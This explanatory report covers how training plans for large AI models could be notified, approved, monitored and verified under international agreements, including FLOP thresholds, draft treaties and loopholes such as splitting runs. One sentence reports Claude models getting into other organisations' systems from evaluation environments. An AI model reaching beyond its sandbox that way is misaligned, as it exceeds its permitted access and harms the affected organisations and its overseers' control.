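# Verifying the Training Plans of Large AI Models Under International Agreements

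## What a training plan is and why an agreement might require one

A training plan is a description of how a developer intends to train an AI model, given to a reviewing body before training begins. It covers the code, the data, the amount of computing, the chips and the building that houses them, the schedule and the safeguards. Developers already write similar plans for their own use, because a large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks and one bad setting can waste the whole run. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would have a state, or an international staff working for many states, review the plan. The reviewers could ask questions about it and, in some versions, reject it. The hope is that states that do not trust one another could then limit the training of the most capable models, each with some assurance that the others were keeping to the same limits.

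No such agreement was in force in December 2026. Researchers have drafted treaty texts, but no government has adopted one, and no international body has the power to approve or refuse a training run.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the function does. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

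The first stage, pre-training, uses most of the text. Software draws a batch of tokens from the training data, the model predicts the next token at each position, and a formula measures how far the predictions are from the actual next tokens. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. An optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This sequence is one step, and a run repeats it hundreds of thousands or millions of times.

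Two runs of the same code can produce quite different models, depending on the data, the order of the batches, and settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the batch size and the random seed that fixes the starting weights. A plan that gave only the size of the model and the amount of computing would leave most of these choices unspecified. If a developer swapped 5 per cent of the text for papers on virology, the chips would draw the same power for the same number of days, so an observer outside the building could not detect the change.

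The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. Engineers do this mainly so that they lose hours of work rather than weeks if hardware fails. Checkpoints are also the natural places for anyone checking the run later to compare it with the developer's plan.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. It usually begins with further training on example answers, generally followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores the attempts, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Reinforcement learning is difficult to cover in a training plan, partly because the model generates much of the data during the run.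 The plan can list the tasks and graders but cannot include the generated text. In many tasks the model also has tools such as a command line or a web browser, so its actions can have effects outside the data centre unless the developer has sealed the environment properly.

### Estimating the size of a run

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised a simple estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

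C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the total compute in FLOP. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, takes about twice as many operations, or four.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Training one with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a small run by 2026 standards. Meta's openly released Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has similar numbers of parameters and training tokens.

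The run's length depends on the hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit in this field, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that figure, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40 per cent of the peak, 1,024 H100s perform about 4.06 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and 9 × 10²³ operations take 2.2 million seconds.

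| Quantity | Example run |
|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 10 billion, dense |
| Training tokens (D) | 15 trillion |
| Computing (6ND) | 9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Hardware | 1,024 H100s at 40% utilisation |
| Duration | about 26 days, or 630,000 chip-hours |
| Steps, at 4 million tokens a batch | 3.75 million, about 0.6 seconds each |
| Weights alone, at two bytes each | 20 gigabytes |

These figures are approximate. The same run takes 34 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 21 days at 50 per cent, so a plan to finish in 26 days on 1,024 chips assumes a level of efficiency, even if the developer doesn't state it. The formula also leaves out part of the cost of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. For a model of this size working on passages of about 8,000 tokens, including it would add about 15 per cent. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only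 some of the parameters, N has to be the number used per token, not the total. The formula fits reinforcement learning badly, because the chips also generate attempts, at roughly 2N operations a token, and the developer then discards many of them. An honest developer's estimate could easily differ from the final count by a fifth, so any agreement that relies on FLOP figures needs a rule for counting operations and a margin for error.

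### Why review would come before the run

The main reason to review a training run beforehand is that a finished model is hard to take back. The weights in the example are a 20-gigabyte file, which a thief can copy and the developer can use internally before any outsider has examined it. By then the developer has also spent the money and will push to use the model. Models can also cause harm before they become products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems from evaluation environments, and similar disclosures from Meta and OpenAI. A filed plan also lets a verifier check later whether the run followed it. Without one, a developer can claim that it intended whatever it did. But reviewers cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they have to reason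 from its size, its data and the behaviour of earlier models, and they may be wrong.

### Notifying, approving, monitoring and verifying

Discussions of AI agreements tend to conflate four activities, often calling them all "verification". These activities require different powers and evidence, and an agreement can include any of them without the others.

- *Notifying* is telling a body about a run. The developer in the example would send in its figures (10 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, 1,024 chips, a starting date) and could begin without waiting for a reply.
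- *Approving* means that the run may not begin until the body has agreed to it. The body then needs criteria for its decision, a deadline and the legal power to refuse.
- *Monitoring* is observation while the run goes on, for instance of power use, chip activity or training logs. If all 1,024 chips were still busy on day 40 of a 26-day run, a monitor would have 14 days to ask about. At the same rate that is enough for another 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half the planned run over again.
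- *Verifying* is establishing whether a claim is true on evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. The claim might be that the extra 14 days went on repairs and restarts, or that the training data were the data in the plan.

If an agreement requires approval for training runs but not verification, nobody checks that the runs match what was approved. An agreement could also let states verify one another's claims about runs that none of them had any right to forbid. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification is valuable because it gives each country confidence that the other is upholding a shared commitment, and it examines how to turn a broad governance goal into concrete claims that someone can check. A training plan can supply many of those claims. A state can't check a promise to "train safely", but it could in principle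 check that a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens from specified files, in a specified order, on specified chips. The methods for doing this may not all be ready, since the paper describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity.

### The nearest existing practice

The European Union has the closest thing to a legal duty to report a training run. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so counts as posing systemic risk, once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will.

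Under the second half of that deadline, notice can fall due before a run has finished, and perhaps before it has begun. A developer that settles on 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens can immediately calculate that the run will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission accordingly told providers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run starts. The example run, at 9 per cent of the threshold, would not require notice.

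Article 52 requires the provider to send only the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice is a computing figure and the basis for it. The provider may add arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It need not submit data lists, code or a schedule for review, or wait for an answer before training. Providers of models in this class also have separate duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began in August 2026, mainly concern the market. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that fails to comply. In the terms above, this is notification with some supervision afterwards, and it binds only providers that place models on the EU market.

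The United States has no comparable federal statute. It has a voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leading figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces its main passages. Each company agrees to use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory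 requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine notes.

Officials and companies have since set deadlines for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December that each signatory would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance. This is more follow-through than voluntary AI pledges have usually had. However, the accord has auditors judge whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether a particular training run should go ahead. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the accord has no provision for another state to see them.

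None of this applies across borders, and an international agreement on training plans would be worth little without the United States and China. Their talks are at an early stage. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports an announcement by China's Commerce Ministry that the first official AI dialogue under the current arrangement took place in September 2026, as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments made the dialogue a standing one and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.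 Neither quoted passage mentions limits on training, declarations of planned runs or inspections.

Little has been put in writing since. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful common ground, but these tests would take place after training had ended.

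Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The commitment has no provision for verification, and it would be hard to verify.

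The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way") in the Taiwanese outlet UDN. No account of its outcome appears to have come out by early December. The surrounding politics do not favour anything as intrusive as reviewing training plans. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. VOA quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

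## Which training runs would need approval

Perhaps the most detailed draft treaty on AI training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, divide training runs into three bands by the amount of computing they use:

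- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer may train without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's state must report the run in advance, inspectors must approve it in writing, and the technical body may monitor it.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train. For post-training the ban starts lower, at 10²³.

Under this draft, a covered run therefore uses more than 10²² FLOP and at most 10²⁴, or at most 10²³ if it is post-training. The technical body can also authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, some of which could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limits, as does MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

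The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by gradients (the step-by-step corrections described earlier) or by another search or learning method. The definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and large searches for good settings. Post-training means any training run after a model's pre-training, as well as all training of models that existed before the agreement. According to the commentary, the lower limit is there because of those older models. Many of them took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and their weights are public, so a treaty can't stop people using them, but it might stop people substantially improving them.

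### Counting the operations

Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Under the draft, a developer counts both the actual operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and the higher figure applies. A million 8-bit operations therefore count as a million, not half a million, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't allow a developer more operations. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines for general-purpose models, counts operations equally in every format, which gives the same count as the draft for 8-bit and 16-bit training. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), co-written by Andrea Miotti, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern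 run, and the treaty gives no conversion rate.

The example run from the previous section, at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, falls just inside the reviewed band. Adding 15 per cent for attention brings it to about 1.04 × 10²⁴, which the MIRI draft would ban. Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the example run's total from about 6ND operations to 8ND, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission tells providers not to count this recomputation, but the MIRI draft counts "mathematical operations done", which seems to include it.

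The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. The MIRI draft calls for an estimate of total FLOP but sets no margin of error. A 30 per cent margin is tolerable for a rule that requires notification, but less so for one that imposes a ban. To stay legal even if a run used 30 per cent more compute than estimated, a developer would have to plan for no more than 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the example run would have to be smaller. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the limit applied to the estimate or to the final count.

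### How the limits compare with current models

The draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At 40 per cent utilisation they need about 18 days. Scher and colleagues also get 7.3 days, but they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, which gives the same rate. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore cross the reporting limit within weeks, but would need years to reach the ban.

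Other proposals and laws set quite different thresholds. The 2023 treaty draft would regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would stop training above 10²⁵ unless the developer could guarantee safety.

| Limit (FLOP) | What it triggers | Time on 1,024 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation, in the 2023 treaty draft | 41 minutes |
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring, in the MIRI draft | 7 hours |
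| 10²³ | Ban on post-training, in the MIRI draft | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on all training, in the MIRI and 2023 drafts | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, in the EU AI Act; ban unless safe, in PauseAI's proposal | 9 months |
| 10²⁶ | "Frontier model" status, in California's SB 53 | 8 years |

The largest training run known by late 2025 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Even some models that anyone can download exceeded MIRI's limits. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

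The reviewed band would include many ordinary training runs. The Commission's annex lists eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which used from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. All eight would have needed approval, although several are small enough to run on a laptop. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models at or above 10²³ FLOP, with another 126 possible. Scher and colleagues put the number above 10²⁴ at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. The difference is roughly 100 to 280 models in the upper part of the band alone. The number of plans to review would be higher, because these counts cover only known models and developers also carry out experiments and failed runs that outsiders never hear about.

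### Cases the definition handles badly

**Further training of an openly released model.** Suppose someone downloads Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and trains it on 100 million tokens of specialist text. By the 6ND formula, this takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 13 minutes on 16 H100s. They could train on 2,000 times as much text before having to report anything. Yet small amounts of further training can matter. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that rapidly changed the capabilities of open models, using fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the computing used in the original training.

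The fraction comes from the EU's test. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For gpt-oss-120B, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 times MIRI's limit on post-training. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging by changes in behaviour instead. Behaviour is closer to what regulators care about, but they can observe the change only after training.

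**Training on another model's outputs.** In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to write training text for a smaller "student". Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion. At 2N operations per token, writing the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on the selected text takes only 6 × 10²² FLOP. Writing text does not optimise any parameters, so on a plain reading of the MIRI draft only the student's training counts, and the run falls in the reviewed band. The Commission would also count the compute used to write the text, including the text that was discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible. MIRI's limits would ban the project if compute were counted this way. Neither approach counts the compute used to train the teacher.

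MIRI's draft partly guards against distillation. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft treats data generation as a technique. The technical body could therefore forbid distillation in reviewed runs by leaving it off the list, but this would not cover a student model small enough to train with less than 10²² FLOP.

**Many reinforcement learning runs on one base model.** The ban applies to any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. A developer could stay under this limit by carrying out ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, one on programming, one on mathematics and so on, and the final model would have had 9 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training. Inspectors would see each of the ten runs. If the developer used a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP instead, nobody would have to report any of them. The draft counts a large search for good settings as a training run, which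 suggests that its drafters would group related runs, but it has no general rule for doing so. Developers also update their products often. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, observes that this makes new models hard to tell from modified old ones.

Another question is whether the total for a reinforcement learning run should include the computation used to generate text. A developer that trains on a quarter of the model's attempts generates four tokens for each one it keeps. For a model with N parameters, each token kept takes 6N operations for training and 8N for generation, so counting generation more than doubles the total.

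Engineers can sometimes merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights. Merging two models with 10 billion parameters each takes tens of billions of operations, which a phone could do. It involves no search or learning, so it may not count as a training run under the MIRI draft. The Commission includes the computing used to train the original models, so merging two models trained with 9 × 10²³ operations each would give a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴. If both descended from the same base model, a sensible rule would count the base once, but the annex does not address this.

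A developer could avoid the need for approval by splitting one run into several. It could stop the example run after 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, save a checkpoint and start a "new" run from it. A hundred such pieces would add up to the whole run. An agreement could prevent this by treating any run that starts from saved weights as a continuation and including the compute already used to train those weights in its total.

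A training run can also be split across many small sites that exchange results over ordinary networks. The MIRI draft already prohibits this, because it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. Detecting it is harder, since each site looks innocent on its own. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a researcher's simulations of such networks and concludes that the original definition of a cluster left a gap. MIRI responded by capping an unregistered cluster's total chip memory as well as its speed, and estimates that this change would nearly double an evader's costs. The estimate extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried, and the full report had not been published when the post came out. Finding hidden chips is a separate problem, but the definition must at least make each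 site's operators liable for the whole run.

### Counting a model's ancestry

Most of these cases would go away if an agreement counted all the computing in a model's history. The total would include the computing used to train the base model, any models that generated some of the training text, and the ancestors of those models, back to a fixed date. One version sets the date at September 2021, before generated text had spread widely on the web. A developer who starts from random weights and uses only data that provably existed by then would have no earlier models to trace.

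Under this rule, the compute used to train a teacher model would be added to the student's total, so a student trained with 6 × 10²² FLOP and a teacher trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would count as slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could not lower the total by splitting a run, merging models or doing several reinforcement learning runs in sequence.

This would be very hard to administer, though. A typical 15-trillion-token dataset contains many web pages written since 2021, some of them by chatbots. On a strict reading, one page from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would put the example run ten times over the ban. A proportional rule would avoid that absurd result, but the developer would have to know which model wrote which page, and nobody can reliably tell. The developer would also need figures that other companies often keep secret about their models. The technical body would need a register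 of models and their parents, a way to avoid counting shared ancestors twice, and archives whose dates everyone trusted.

The Commission's approach is much narrower than this. It excludes publicly accessible generated text because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computing that directly contributes to parameter updates, and allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. A workable compromise for a treaty might be to count only the ancestors for which the developer has records: the starting weights, any merged weights, and text the developer generated privately. That would address splitting, merging and repeated reinforcement learning, but a developer could still build a strong student model from a teacher model's published outputs.

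### Whether computing is the right trigger

A computing threshold can be applied before training, when there is no model to test, because the developer can calculate the computing from its plan. Models trained with more computing also tend to be more capable. Large amounts of computing need expensive, specialised chips, so outsiders have some chance of checking the figure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, ends by proposing its own computing threshold.

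Current science does not seem to offer a way to apply capability limits before a training run, though MIRI would prefer such limits if it did.

The link between computing and capability is weaker. Researchers have measured how a model's prediction error falls as computing grows, but these "scaling laws" hold the algorithms and data quality fixed, and prediction error is only a rough guide to what a model can do. MIRI accepts that nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, and calls its 10²⁴ limit a gamble. It chose a low number because it thinks a limit set too high could be fatal, while one set too low would deprive the world of useful models. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than MIRI does would reasonably choose a higher limit.

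Supporters also argue that a computing threshold spares small developers, which is true at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP but largely untrue under MIRI's limits. Erben and colleagues recommend thresholds for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, while MIRI's limits have a different purpose. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, as MIRI estimates, one of 10²² would cost about ten thousand, which a university group could easily spend.

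The most serious difficulty is that developers keep finding better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computing required falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and others attribute a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer alone, the design behind current language models.

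The true rate may be much higher. A December 2025 post from MIRI is titled "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year". Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing needed to match a capability that an earlier model has reached. At 60-fold a year, the hundredfold gap between MIRI's two main limits would close in under 14 months. This is one group's analysis, and matching an old model is easier than surpassing the best one, so the figure can't be used to predict when someone could train a superintelligence under the limit. But at that rate, a threshold could go out of date between the signing of a treaty and its entry into force, which MIRI imagined would come one to two years after it wrote.

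The usual response is to make the thresholds adjustable. The 2023 treaty draft requires a review at least once a year, on the expectation that dangerous systems will need less computing over time, and MIRI's draft allows much faster changes. But lowering the limits also means monitoring smaller clusters. If the 16-H100 allowance fell threefold a year, it would be below two chips after two years and would then reach ordinary consumer machines. For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Without such restrictions, a computing threshold could delay the training of a given capability, probably by a few years at most on these figures.

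**Computing at use time.** Many recent models produce better answers when they use more computing on each question. Erben and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 as an example, and give this as one reason why pre-training computing has become a worse guide to capability. A limit on training does not restrict computing at use time. MIRI proposes setting the training limit so low that no new model would be dangerous, however long it worked on a problem. But its draft would let people keep using the 50 to 100 older models above 10²⁴ FLOP. In its post on thresholds, MIRI judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Negotiators would have to reassess this for every model released before the agreement took effect, and if they disagreed with MIRI, they would need controls on use as well as training.

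A model trained on a narrow body of scientific data could be hazardous at a scale far below 10²² FLOP. The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that computing thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. An agreement could add other triggers. PauseAI would cover a general model that has more than 10¹² parameters, uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The capability test could catch a strong model trained with little compute, but it relies on a forecast. It would also cover many unremarkable models by now, because GPT-4 dates from 2023.

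PauseAI also suggests requiring approval for models above a size such as 1 billion parameters. That threshold would miss some models that took more compute to train than models it would cover. On the Commission's list, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10²².

An agreement could instead apply to developers rather than individual runs. Any organisation that used more than a set amount of computing for AI in a year would have to file plans for all but its smallest runs. Splitting a project into a hundred pieces would no longer help a developer avoid review, and reviewers would see the series of reinforcement learning runs together. This test might miss a new company or a secret state laboratory, so it works best alongside a limit on individual runs. California's SB 53 partly combines the two, applying some duties only to developers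 that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in a year.

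## Who submits the plan and who approves it

Only the developer knows what it intends to do, so it must write the plan. In most proposals, though, a government submits the plan and is responsible if the developer doesn't follow it. This is because treaties bind states, and a state, unlike an international body, can order a company on its territory to wait, admit visitors or hand over records. A technical body reads the plan, and inspectors, who may work for that body or for another government, carry out checks at the data centre. A political council of member governments appoints the head of the technical body, sets policy and may hear appeals.

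In practice these roles overlap. If the developer is a state laboratory, the state party is vouching for its own plan. If national inspectors make the final decision, the people who approve a training run may answer to a rival government.

It can also be unclear which state should file. Suppose a company in Singapore rents the example run's 1,024 chips in a Malaysian data centre that belongs to an American firm. Three governments have some claim to jurisdiction, and each might leave the filing to the others. The state that hosts the chips is probably the best choice, because its officials can enter the building. But the developer's home state is better placed to question the engineers, so an agreement could ask for its signature too.

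### Approval by silence

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the technical body decide whether to approve a plan. For the example run, the developer's state would submit all the training code and the estimate of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. It would also let the technical body's staff see all the data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. The staff could ask for any other documents. If they had not responded after 30 days, the run would count as approved.

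The example run takes 26 days, so the standard 30-day review would last longer than the training. Keeping 1,024 chips idle for the whole review would waste about 737,000 chip-hours, while the run itself uses 630,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the idle time would cost about $1.5 million. Most developers would use the chips for other work during the review, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model, and would lose much less.

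The technical body can extend the 30-day limit as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A state can appeal against excessive delay, but the appeal goes either to the Director, who runs the organisation causing the delay, or to the Executive Council. The article on training provides no similar appeal against a refusal. The only ground for refusal it lists is that the state gave the staff too little access to the data. It sets no standard for how dangerous a plan must look before the staff should refuse it.

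This gives a cautious official a strong reason to keep extending. If she approves a run that goes wrong, everyone will know she approved it, and if she refuses, she has to defend the refusal. An extension requires only a notice, and few people will hear about a useful model delayed by six months. The rule therefore protects developers when the technical body forgets about them, but does little to stop it from stalling on purpose.

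Waiting times also add up. On the example hardware, the ten successive reinforcement learning runs in the previous section would take about 26 days in total. If the developer can't write the plan for one run until it has seen the result of the last, and each review takes the full 30 days, it will also spend 300 days waiting. The draft partly addresses this by letting the Executive Council, by a two-thirds vote, grant particular kinds of activity a presumption of approval. A developer could also submit the whole series as one plan, if the reviewers were willing to judge runs whose starting point did not yet exist.

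The technical body has to keep plans confidential unless it finds that a run violates the treaty, so a rival government would not normally see the training code through official channels.

### Two national signatures

MIRI's November 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, shifts the decision from international staff to the American and Chinese governments. It would station inspectors from both countries at monitored data centres, and a run in the reviewed band could start only after both sides had approved it in writing.

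The first version's commentary described the rule for these runs as "reporting but not approval", although the article itself required approval. A later version drops the phrase.

Because approval has to be in writing, a plan that gets no response is not approved. This matters even when nobody is acting in bad faith. The US government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025. If a future shutdown kept the American inspectors at home, no new covered run could begin anywhere in the world until the shutdown ended.

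The case for the rule is that the United States and China don't trust each other and may not trust an international staff either. If both must sign, neither has to rely on the other or on the staff. Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement can respond faster if few parties have to consent to changes. Their Executive Council starts with only these two members and decides by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body.

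If the American inspector refused the example run, the developer's state could appeal to the Council, where the United States would also have a seat. Overturning the refusal would presumably require consensus, so an appeal could succeed only if the United States agreed to it.

The United States and China would each have some reason not to block the other's harmless training runs, because each could expect the other to retaliate. An Indian company or a French university would lack this protection, because India and France have no inspectors whose approval the United States or China needs. Mutual restraint also does not always favour safety. If both governments had risky projects, they could agree to approve each other's.

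Inspectors would also learn a great deal from the plans. A Chinese inspector can't judge an American plan without seeing how the American developer trains its models, and would keep that knowledge afterwards. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

The draft uses the opposite default for emergency changes to the limits. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can lower a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP while the example plan is under review, the run immediately becomes illegal. If one of the two governments then withholds its consent, the old limit returns after 30 days and the run is eligible again. A single government can therefore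 stop any run or undo any emergency tightening by doing nothing.

### National licences under international certification

The developer could submit its plan to its national regulator, which would grant or refuse a licence under standards agreed between states. An international organisation would then check the regulator rather than the training run, so the plan would not have to leave the country.

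*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a version of this in which an international organisation would certify jurisdictions, much as international bodies already audit how states oversee aviation and shipping. Participating states would refuse to import goods produced using AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national rules, which could include approval before training, with an international agency to harmonise and monitor them. Under this proposal, a state without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The aim is to assure governments that no unsafe or secret frontier training takes place without their knowledge and oversight.

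Approval by a national regulator would probably be the quickest option for the example run. The regulator speaks the developer's language, can visit at short notice, and can be taken to court if it delays. Rival states can't read the code or stop the run.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the regulator belongs to a country that wants its own companies to succeed. The regulator can have strict rules but apply them leniently, and a certifying body that visits every few years may take a long time to notice. Civil aviation has worked this way for decades and become very safe, but it has had serious failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and regulators elsewhere largely accepted its judgement. Two crashes then killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the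 second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

Other countries could see that the aircraft had crashed, but a badly licensed training run might leave no such evidence outside the company. The penalties are also indiscriminate. Cutting a country off from chips because its regulator approved three doubtful plans would punish its hospitals and universities, and certifiers would hesitate to do it, especially to the United States or China. This design therefore suits states that broadly trust one another's institutions better than it suits rivals.

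### Declaration without approval

An agreement could also require a declaration and monitoring without giving anyone the power to reject the plan. Nuclear safeguards work roughly like this. Under the current standard rule, a state must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it, and send preliminary design information. The agency uses this information to plan its inspections but cannot forbid the facility.

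Under such a rule, the example run could start at once. If the technical body needed 30 days to study the file, it would finish four days after the training ended. A compulsory waiting period of, for example, 30 days would give another government that disliked the plan time to complain, ask questions or threaten consequences before training began, although the developer could still go ahead at the end.

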